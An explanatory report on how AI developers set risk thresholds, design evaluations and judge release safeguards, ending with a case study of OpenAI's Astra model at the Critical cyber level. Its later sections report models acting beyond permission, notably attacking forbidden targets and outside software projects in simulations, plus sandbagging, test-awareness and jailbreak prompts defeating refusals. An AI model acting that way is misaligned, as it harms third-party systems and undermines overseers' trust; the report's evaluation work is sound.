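A model can cross a capability threshold and still be judged safe enough to release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The launch followed two days later, accompanied by OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's Critical level therefore allows release, but it requires adequate safeguards during development as well as before deployment, and the company must halt further development until it has specified them.

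Meta combines the two ideas. A model can reach Meta's Critical level because it would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned deployment. Two models with identical abilities could therefore get different labels if Meta planned to publish the weights of one and keep the other on its own servers.

Developers are vaguer about the release threshold than about the capability threshold. Google requires the increase in the likelihood of harm to fall to "an acceptable level" and admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the company doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards meet this standard. That reading seems right, though a precise number would be little better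 unless someone could measure it.

### Using the routes a second time

To judge the remaining risk, developers go back to the routes and look for steps that a safeguard could block. OpenAI's staff begin with the plausible ways severe harm could happen in a particular deployment, match each with specific safeguards, then decide how to measure those safeguards and how well each must perform. For Astra, OpenAI identified two routes: malicious people using the model, and a misaligned model taking unauthorised actions. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps with malicious users but does little about a model that acts without any such request. A misaligned model could also take unauthorised actions during internal development, before the public has access.

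Meta usually repeats the threat modelling with the safeguards in place, to see how far the model still contributes to a scenario.

Developers also use the routes to decide how hard a model should be to steal. Google bases its recommendations on a scale from the research organisation RAND. For its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threshold, Google recommends level "2+", reasoning that the actors who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be among the more capable thieves. It recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, because whoever obtained it might quickly build something much more powerful.

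In May 2025, Anthropic used similar reasoning to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard at the time had to stop. Its weapons threat models involved many users gaining access to an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought was more likely to happen through a general way around the safeguards than through theft. The few employees who might manage a theft therefore added little risk. But if a single group could do the same damage with one stolen copy, the exclusion would be a mistake however good the rest of the security was.

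In a safety case, the developer argues that the remaining risk is acceptable by making a claim about each route to harm and supporting it with evidence. For misuse, the developer might argue that malicious users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch those who do before they cause too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. The test results must support whichever claims the developer relies on.

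Google requires a safety case when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. Its reviews originally covered external launches, but *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extended them to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. OpenAI is more tentative, describing safety cases as an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). The company doubts that it can easily make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

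A safety case, like a threshold, is only as complete as the list of routes behind it.

### The dispute over baselines

Suppose that without AI the chance of a certain attack in a given year is 1%, and that each new model from any developer adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk from the models already available. Each increase looks minor, but after ten releases the chance is 3%, a gradual buildup known as risk creep. A developer that compared the risk after the tenth release with the risk at a fixed date before the first would find the full increase of two percentage points.

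Now suppose an eleventh model adds no risk, because anyone who wanted its help could already get it elsewhere. Measured against the fixed date, it still looks as dangerous as the tenth. If its developer withholds it, the chance of an attack stays at 3%, and people who would have used the model for medicine or cyberdefence can't.

The best argument for a fixed baseline is that somebody has to keep track of the total risk. If every developer measures only the risk its own model adds, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and companies can lower the standard for each other without coordinating. The best argument for a moving baseline is that a decision should depend on what it changes. Withholding a model whose capabilities are already available elsewhere gives up its benefits without improving safety.

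Both arguments are sound, and the companies now largely combine them. They tend to set the threshold against a fixed or AI-free baseline, then consider rivals' models when deciding whether to release their own. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, but when it judges the remaining risk it can take account of similarly capable public models with weaker safeguards. OpenAI compares a model's help with weapons to the tools available in 2021, but may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In June 2025 the Forum described Meta as counting other frontier models in its baseline, but Meta now compares its cyber scenarios with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities".

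This is an improvement because a developer has to record that a model is dangerous before it can argue that releasing it makes little difference. It also makes the safeguards against risk creep depend on the conditions for making that argument. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Google treats other public models as one consideration among several and sets no comparable conditions.

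Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If industry-wide risk is high and the company justifies going ahead partly because its share of that risk is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

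Anthropic defines this kind of argument in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. "Unavoidably" fits a model that anyone can download, since nobody can recall every copy, but it fits a rival's closed model much less well because the rival could still improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Two companies with closed models could each treat the other's as unavoidable, and then neither would have a reason to act first.

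### Anthropic's separation of plans from recommendations

Anthropic rewrote its policy around this problem in February 2026. The third version has four main components: a table of thresholds and safeguards, a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals for improvement, a Risk Report every three to six months, and governance rules. For each threshold, the table separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

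Anthropic's plans for itself can differ greatly from what it recommends for the industry. For novel weapons, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses, and to help policymakers detect and respond to the most worrying routes. It recommends that developers across the industry have a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get round the safeguards or use a stolen model to cause catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require security at roughly RAND's level 4, and it does not promise to reach that level alone.

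Under its previous policy, Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It now argues that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. In its view, if one developer paused while the rest continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

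One criticism is that an unconditional promise matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic has dropped its promise for that situation. Every other developer can reason the same way about Anthropic, so a policy designed around a collective action problem could make the problem worse, because each company's refusal to act alone gives the others evidence that restraint is futile. Anthropic also describes its Roadmap goals as "not hard commitments".

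Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match their overall protection or delay until it can. But Anthropic judges the evidence itself, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions are met.

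A modest plan that a company carries out may be worth more than a promise it would abandon under pressure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training on the company's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it resumed on 28 August. This is a little evidence that a leading developer can slow down alone, at least for weeks. But Anthropic worries about a pause long enough for a developer to lose its place at the frontier, which no developer has tried.

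### Why the thresholds moved

In September 2025, Google added a harmful manipulation level for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Flynn and colleagues explain that the level builds on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Google labels the level exploratory and accepts that the harm would develop more slowly than in other domains and that society could defend itself. It treats these as reasons for lighter security but keeps the threshold.

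Five months earlier, OpenAI had done the opposite and removed persuasion from its framework, saying that many of the risks needed society-wide solutions and that the category didn't meet its criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society would have to address part of the problem but thought OpenAI still had a responsibility, and pointed to its earlier Critical threshold, which described content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act. His objection has some force, since OpenAI says that defences against pandemics and cyberattacks also need public policy, yet it kept thresholds for both.

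Google's other major change was to add lower thresholds. In September 2025 it had narrowed its Critical Capability Levels to focus on the threats that needed the most rigorous treatment. That left more of the dangerous behaviour below the critical threshold, and in April 2026 it introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe. Flynn and colleagues say the aim is to spot less extreme risks sooner.

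There are two so far. The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear one covers the same low to medium resourced actors as the critical level, but smaller-scale attacks. The other concerns misalignment. A model reaches it when it is aware enough of its situation, and capable enough of getting around basic oversight, that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control without further safeguards. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, since doubt alone is enough for a model to reach the threshold.

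A model at one of Google's Tracked Capability Levels already poses a danger, though a lesser one than a model at a critical level, whether or not its successors become more capable. Google's "alert thresholds" are different, because they are early warnings that a model may soon reach a critical level. Before releasing a model at a tracked level externally, Google must assess the remaining risk and find it acceptable, but it doesn't have to write a safety case. Cyber and manipulation have no tracked level yet.

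Anthropic changed its thresholds because it lost confidence in setting the details in advance. Its 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with specific controls, like the safety levels of biological laboratories. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on pre-specified tests, which could miss emerging risks or be too cautious, and began requiring a case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the next level's tests ahead of time, having found that dangerous abilities don't emerge in clearly defined groups. The 2026 version keeps the old levels as labels for existing safeguards. For future models, it sets out what the developer must argue and which attackers the argument must cover.

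OpenAI is revising its approach too. In August 2026, after the first signs that Astra might be Critical, the company said it needed something broader than its current framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

Anthropic's change lets developers use better evidence as it appears, but they could also accept a weak argument. An argument is harder for an outsider to check than a list of required controls, because the outsider needs the evidence behind it and enough expertise to disagree. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and says the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are good enough.

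## How do the routes decide which evaluations are run?

Much of the evidence for such arguments comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. Developers have far more tests available than they can usefully run, so they use the routes to choose among them. Analysts split each route into steps and ask specialists which are bottlenecks. Testers then check whether the model would get someone past those steps.

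In Meta's fraud scenario, for example, the scammers are limited by labour. Measuring how many accounts one person could run with the model's help would therefore be more useful than testing persuasive writing, which would reveal little about this route. Two routes to the same harm may also need different tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives the example of a model that might help someone build a weapon and one that might help someone steal it.

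Testers save work by focusing on bottlenecks, because a route is blocked if it has even one step that the attacker can't do alone and the model can't help with. To show that a model doesn't enable any of ten routes, testers need to find at least one such step on each.

Developers also have to decide how much help would remove a bottleneck. In biology, they may compare a novice using the model with a specialist who has a doctorate. If the novice does much worse on the key tasks, developers can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes novices well below expert level don't pose an unacceptable risk. That assumption is less safe if very many novices might try.

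### Three kinds of assessment

The Forum describes three common kinds of assessment, which differ greatly in cost.

| Assessment | What testers do | Time or cost | What a reassuring result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compare the model's scores with those of a model already judged safe | Days, mostly with automated tests | Scores that track the dangerous abilities |
| Bottleneck | Test specific abilities that experts think would remove a bottleneck | A few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold, or longer if the results are worrying | The right choice of bottlenecks |
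| Threat simulation | Act out a large part of a scenario with safe substitutes, often comparing people with and without the model | "Extremely resource intensive" | A realistic simulation with enough participants |

A model can pass a relative assessment if it is less capable than a model that was safe without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as a model that needed safeguards and will have similar ones itself. Any mistake in the old model's assessment carries over to the new one. A series of these comparisons could also lead to risk creep, where small increases in risk add up. To guard against this, many developers decide in advance how large a gain in capability, or how much time since the last full assessment, will trigger a fuller assessment.

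General scores are also a poor guide to new kinds of ability. A model that handles a new type of input might be more useful in a laboratory than its predecessor while scoring lower on general knowledge. The Forum recommends asking specialists whether such an ability changes the threat model. It sees less need for extra tests of some other new abilities, such as a longer memory for text, unless those abilities expand what an attacker could do.

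Bottleneck assessments provide more direct evidence, but only about the steps the experts chose. Threat simulations don't depend on that choice, and the Forum considers them the most direct measure of risk widely available. One form is a trial that compares novices who can use a model with novices who can't. But the organisers give participants a clear goal, a workplace and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. Small samples are another problem. If two of 20 people succeed without the model and four of 20 succeed with it, the success rate has doubled, but chance could easily explain the difference.

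Because simulations cost so much, the Forum suggests running them periodically to measure the risk from AI in general, then applying the results to representative models. Developers can also use them to learn which scores on cheaper tests correspond to real danger.

When most models are nowhere near a threshold, it makes sense to start with the least demanding assessment and move on only if it can't rule out the risk, although developers often run several at once. But if that first assessment wrongly clears a model, developers may never run the more demanding test that would have exposed the mistake. They therefore have good reason to test doubtful cases further, as the Forum says they may.

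### Google's alert thresholds

Google has to test early enough to have time to respond. Before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it runs a "critical capability assessment". This centres on early warning evaluations, which test the scenarios from its threat modelling. For later versions of the model, Google checks whether abilities have changed materially, sometimes with lighter versions of the tests, and repeats the full assessment if the change could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable.

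Google sets each alert threshold low enough to catch a model that may reach the critical level before the next assessment. The gap between the two levels is a safety buffer. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 80, models gain five points a month, and Google tests every three months. A model could gain 15 points between assessments, so the alert threshold has to be 65 or lower. If the rate doubles to ten points a month, Google has to lower the threshold to 50 or test every six weeks. Its framework allows both responses. Real alerts can also draw on expert judgement, so they don't reduce to a single score.

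When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google's staff assess how close it is to the critical level, bringing in outside experts "as needed", and draw up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards. But if they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may change the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when the original threshold was a poor guess, but it also means the company can change its own threshold after a model has reached it.

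Changes to the method can make alerts hard to compare over time. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google at first couldn't rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it hadn't. Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the alert threshold, but it was assessed under a revised framework that Google describes as better calibrated to real-world harm. Because the framework changed, outsiders can't infer from these results that Gemini 3 Pro was less dangerous, though the revision may well have been an improvement.

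Google also builds a safety margin into its final decision to allow for weaknesses in its tests and threat models. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it records that and applies safeguards accordingly.

### Matching the test to the attacker

A model's score depends heavily on its scaffolding and on how much inference compute testers give it. Scaffolding is software that lets the model use tools, check its work and try again. Inference compute is the computing power it uses while working on a task. Google tries to choose both to fit the scenario, so that it tests the kind of system an attacker would be likely to build.

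The Forum likewise recommends matching the testing effort to what the relevant attackers could do. Amateurs would mostly rely on readily available tools, while a well-resourced group might be able to remove a model's safety training. Developers therefore often test a version that rarely refuses requests. Otherwise, they might mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools. A model with a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has about an 18% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and a 98% chance in 200. In its Gemini 3 Pro cyber tests, Google allowed between 10 and 200 attempts, depending on the model and the difficulty of the task, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This scoring suits a scenario in which attackers lose nothing by failing, but it overstates the danger if the first failure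 would alert the target.

Developers may prefer to err toward too much equipment, since too little can make a dangerous model look safe. But too much can lead them to add safeguards against an attacker who doesn't exist.

For most threats, Google assumes that outsiders may work harder than its testers to get the most out of a model. For AI research, it doesn't expect anyone to put in much more effort than it does itself, so it also uses its own rate of progress as evidence. In the Gemini 3 Pro research tests, it gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each task, to represent a total budget of 32 hours.

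Even a well-matched test goes out of date, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. The Forum suggests adding a margin to the pass mark to allow for this, or treating the result as valid only for a limited time.

### A worked example: from past cyberattacks to 50 test tasks

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process from route to test. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, thought existing cyber tests measured skills but did not show how those skills would change the cost of an attack. They compared their approach to how economists measure inflation, with a representative set of attacks in place of a basket of goods.

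The researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, along with detailed records of breaches from the security firm Mandiant and a public list of major incidents. From these they chose seven typical patterns of attack that were common, could do serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI.

The sample probably has gaps. One of its main sources was an analysis of how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Google's Gemini models. Attackers whom Google hadn't identified, or who ran a downloaded model on their own computers, would be harder to find.

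The researchers divided each pattern into the seven stages of the Cyberattack Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. They used Mandiant's records to list possible bottlenecks, then checked the list by asking experts what it would cost to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including the 2017 NotPetya attack and the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign.

Ten offensive security experts at Google each reviewed two of the attacks. For every stage, they estimated how many days of work and how much direct spending a typical Google security expert would need without AI. They gave ranges and rated their confidence, and a second expert reviewed or commented on every case. The researchers valued the working time at $500,000 a year. They called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources for an attack.

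| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% (11.0% without SolarWinds) | $525,000 ($16,500 without SolarWinds) |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
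| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

On these averages, a model that did all the weaponization and reconnaissance for free would save about 55% of an attacker's resources, so the same resources would cover slightly more than twice as many attacks. A model that did all the installation for free would save about 3%. The ranking gives testers a clear reason to concentrate on some stages, although the SolarWinds figures show how much one case can distort an average from a sample of 13.

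A stage's cost is an imperfect guide to whether it stops people. The experts imagined a competent professional doing the work, but an amateur might be unable to complete a stage that takes a professional an afternoon. That stage would then be a bottleneck for the amateur even if it made up little of the total cost. The 13 cases are also well-known attacks that largely succeeded, so a stage at which would-be attackers usually give up or get caught could appear to have a low cost because the sample mostly leaves those attackers out.

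Rodriguez and colleagues tested the model on 50 tasks from the private library of Pattern Labs, a security company. Because the tasks weren't public, the model was unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. Each was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to find a hidden item in an isolated computer system. Some tasks tested a narrow skill such as avoiding detection, and others required the model to combine several skills in a simulated network.

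The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, allowing it 30 commands per task. It solved 11 of the 50 tasks: both of the trivial ones, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% for operational security (staying hidden), 30% for developing malicious software, 11% for reconnaissance and 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. It often made small errors in long sequences of commands or kept trying minor variations of a plan that wasn't working. The researchers concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities.

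These scores, published in March 2025, are now out of date, but it is still useful to compare them with the ranking of attack phases by resources. The researchers thought that the model's strongest skill mattered most during installation and command and control, which together took less than 10% of the resources on average. Judged by resources alone, this strength was not very worrying. But detection may stop many attackers who never appear among the famous cases. Rodriguez and colleagues were concerned for a different reason, because other developers' tests tended to neglect evasion and persistence.

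The researchers wanted to combine the results into a "cost differential score" showing how much each model could reduce the cost of attacks. They published success rates and a chart of potential savings by stage, but no overall score. A model that solves 30% of the tasks for a stage won't necessarily cut the stage's cost by 30%. It might save almost nothing if a person has to check every answer, or far more if the person can quickly recognise the right ones.

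### From separate steps to whole attacks

By November 2025, the hard tasks were nearly useless because Gemini 3 Pro could solve 11 of the 12. Gemini 2.5 models had solved six, and the model in the original study had solved one under tighter limits. Gemini 3 Pro was above Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google had expected this and had worked with the same outside firm on a new set of tasks that simulated attacks from start to finish. In preliminary results, the model completed none of the 13 new tasks, and Google concluded that it was below the critical level. Models have since advanced a long way, and by September 2026 OpenAI's Astra was at OpenAI's own Critical level for cyber.

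The gap between 11 out of 12 and zero out of 13 is good evidence that a model can pass tests of the separate steps without being able to carry out the whole chain. This is partly because the risk of failure builds up with each step. A model that completes each of seven steps 80% of the time and can't retry will finish all seven about 21% of the time. A model attempting the whole chain also has to decide what to do next and use what it learned earlier, which tests of single steps may not measure.

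But a model that fails to complete the whole chain could still be dangerous in an attacker's hands. Google's critical level concerns how much help people get from the model, whereas the 13 tasks measured what it could do on its own. Someone who could handle the one stage the model kept failing might still get a lot of help with the rest. Google partly addresses this by treating even partial automation of key skills as a way to reduce attackers' costs, and by having experts review the results before it decides. It also kept its cyber safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro.

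Simulated attacks can also exaggerate the danger. The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 cyber report notes that capture-the-flag tasks give the model an explicit goal, while real attackers face more ambiguity. Larger simulated networks often have no defenders trying to stop the attack.

### When a low score is misleading

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few attempts. Developers try to find out which by changing the setup and examining the model's work. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, ran their tests with both Google's scaffolding and Pattern Labs'. Google's reviewers found that Gemini 3 Pro had solved two of the 11 hard tasks through unintended shortcuts. They counted both as successes because they judged that the model could probably have solved them as intended.

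A model might also underperform deliberately. In April 2025, the Forum said that models doing this of their own accord did not yet appear to be a significant risk, though some developers were already introducing checks. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on deliberate underperformance and on whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

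Better testing can't fix a mistake about where the bottlenecks are. A model may be very bad at inventing a new threat but good at helping someone carry out an existing one, so its failure at the first task is weak evidence about the second. Testers can also miss the effect of combining models. If one model has good ideas and another is good at working out the details, an attacker could use both to get past a bottleneck that neither would remove alone. The Forum acknowledges this problem, but developers usually test one model at a time. Threat simulations would help only if the participants had access to both models.

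### When a high score stops being useful

Many tests that are easy to run are better at ruling out danger than at establishing it. Google says the knowledge covered by its multiple-choice science questions is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. A model that does badly on them is therefore less likely to be dangerous, while one that does well may or may not be. Once every new model scores close to the maximum, the test is saturated. It can no longer help rule out danger, and it may not distinguish a modest improvement from a large one.

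Developers respond by building harder tests, as Google did for cyberattacks. It also dropped several older cyber evaluations that added little to the results. But harder tests tend to be slower and more expensive, and if models improve quickly, a developer may not have a replacement ready. The Forum says the developer can then add safeguards as a precaution or move on to a threat simulation. Google's rule has a similar effect, since the company has to act as though a model may have reached the critical level whenever it can't rule that out.

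For cyber risks, the Forum recommends judging a model on the accumulated evidence rather than on any single test. This is sensible because one test can easily mislead. But the Forum admits that the field doesn't yet know which combination of results would show that a model has crossed a threshold, so two developers could reach different decisions from the same scores.

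## What does a published analysis of cyber harm contain?

In August 2026, OpenAI had to judge how dangerous its Astra model was. The company announced its conclusions in stages, so outsiders can follow the case from the first warning to the release.

The question was whether Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things. The first is to work unaided to find unknown flaws, from minor to severe, in many hardened critical systems in real use (those with extra protections against attack), and turn the flaws into working exploits (code that takes advantage of them). The second is to take a high-level goal, then devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

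A model that is excellent at finding flaws might meet the first condition, which describes a skill, but fail the second, which describes a whole operation. For example, it might set off an alarm halfway through a network.

### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached that view the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments. Without waiting to resolve the doubt, it paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

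ExploitBench, a public benchmark, tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in software that browsers use to run code from web pages. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated, since the model could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and exploited that instead.

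OpenAI therefore built a private version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 39.0% according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Memorised answers may explain some of the gap between 100% and 39%, but the scoring may explain a lot of it. The public benchmark gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts fully succeeds. If 39% is the success rate for a single attempt, and attempts are independent, at least one of five would succeed about 92% of the time. Attempts on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figure would be lower. The newer flaws may also be harder.

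The third kind of evidence came from OpenAI's security experts, who set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results but couldn't offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had web access and could direct up to 64 subagents, which are additional AI agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It broke through the operating system's protections within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the products' maintainers and withheld the products' names.

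These experiments match the wording of the threshold much more closely than any benchmark score does, because they involved real targets, new flaws and no human help. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level.

### How hard is a hardened target?

OpenAI also gave the model to Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' offensive cyber abilities. The table combines Irregular's results with two of OpenAI's own tests.

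| Test | What the model had to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Work out how 262 program files function without the source code, counting the best of four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Exploit 22 pieces of software inspired by OpenAI's internal systems | 10 | 1 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Solve 226 challenges involving flaws in real software and hardware | 86 | 34 |
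| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete each of ten long attack scenarios at least once | 9 | 6 |
| Atomic Challenges, evasion (Irregular) | Avoid detection | 52% | 51% |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems. Astra had improved greatly at finding flaws but hardly at all at avoiding detection. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

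That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding, since both conditions for the Critical level require hardened targets. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened", and Astra may have had more time and computing power in OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI also described successful attacks on only one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, which is a small sample for a conclusion about "many" critical systems.

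OpenAI could have cited Irregular's result as a credible reason to keep Astra at the lower High level, which would have required less of the company. Its choice of the stricter level is some evidence that it applied the threshold in good faith.

Later testing also supports the decision. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its design had gone through a security review, and nobody had planted a way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models found and exploited a route through the network on their own. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs. AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get the models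 to do. The test is relevant to the second condition, the whole operation, for which OpenAI had published less evidence in September.

### The first pathway: malicious users

Once Astra was at the Critical level, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards covered misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, the two routes it had identified.

For malicious users, OpenAI considered three catastrophic scenarios:

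- an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system
- disruption of critical infrastructure, such as industrial control systems
- a major intrusion into international financial systems, with consequences in the billions of dollars

For each scenario, staff assessed whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attacker needs. They considered both well-resourced groups and smaller operations, and looked at whole campaigns because requests that are acceptable individually can be harmful together. OpenAI published the scenarios without estimating how much easier Astra would make them to carry out. Readers can therefore see what the company worried about and what the model can do, but they largely have to trust the company about how the two are connected.

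OpenAI uses three layers of safeguards for this pathway: it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, automated monitors check conversations and block dangerous answers, and staff can restrict or ban suspicious accounts. To test the refusal training alone, OpenAI used prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help. Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI had built the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half of them came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra hadn't simply learned to recognise that attacker's style.

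About one prompt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, which is why the other layers matter. Four outside companies tried to bypass the full set of safeguards and found no weakness serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated search did find new ways to get help with exploits, and the company says it has added protections against them. These findings are a sign of thorough testing, but they also make it likely that other weaknesses remain.

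The last layer is control over who gets the full model. In its default form, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for vetted defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol, a less dangerous model, had completed 5% by default, so an ordinary user who simply asked for such an exploit would have been slightly less likely to get one from Astra.

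However, anyone who gets through the vetting or takes over a vetted account can still use the ability, and OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company acknowledges that the restriction will also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses.

### The second pathway: the model acting without permission

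To keep Astra from attacking systems on its own initiative, OpenAI relied mainly on training it to stay within its instructions. As a second safeguard, OpenAI added monitors that examine the model's written reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

OpenAI based one test on the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into another company's systems. Testers gave each model extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in about 55% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, without production safeguards. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

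AISI got a much more worrying result when it simulated hard cyber tests in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Every system in these tests was imaginary, and AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such behaviour.

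AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published after the launch, reports that Astra made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and an earlier model. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a higher rate than the 12% in the system card, perhaps because the two figures cover different sets of runs. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation. AISI couldn't tell how much this affected its behaviour, so the rate in a real network might be lower.

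Astra therefore behaved better than its predecessor when the forbidden target was a planted server, but worse when the target was the open internet. OpenAI included AISI's early figures in the system card on launch day, along with its own conclusion that Astra was better aligned overall. Six days later, it amended the card to stress that a test without failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

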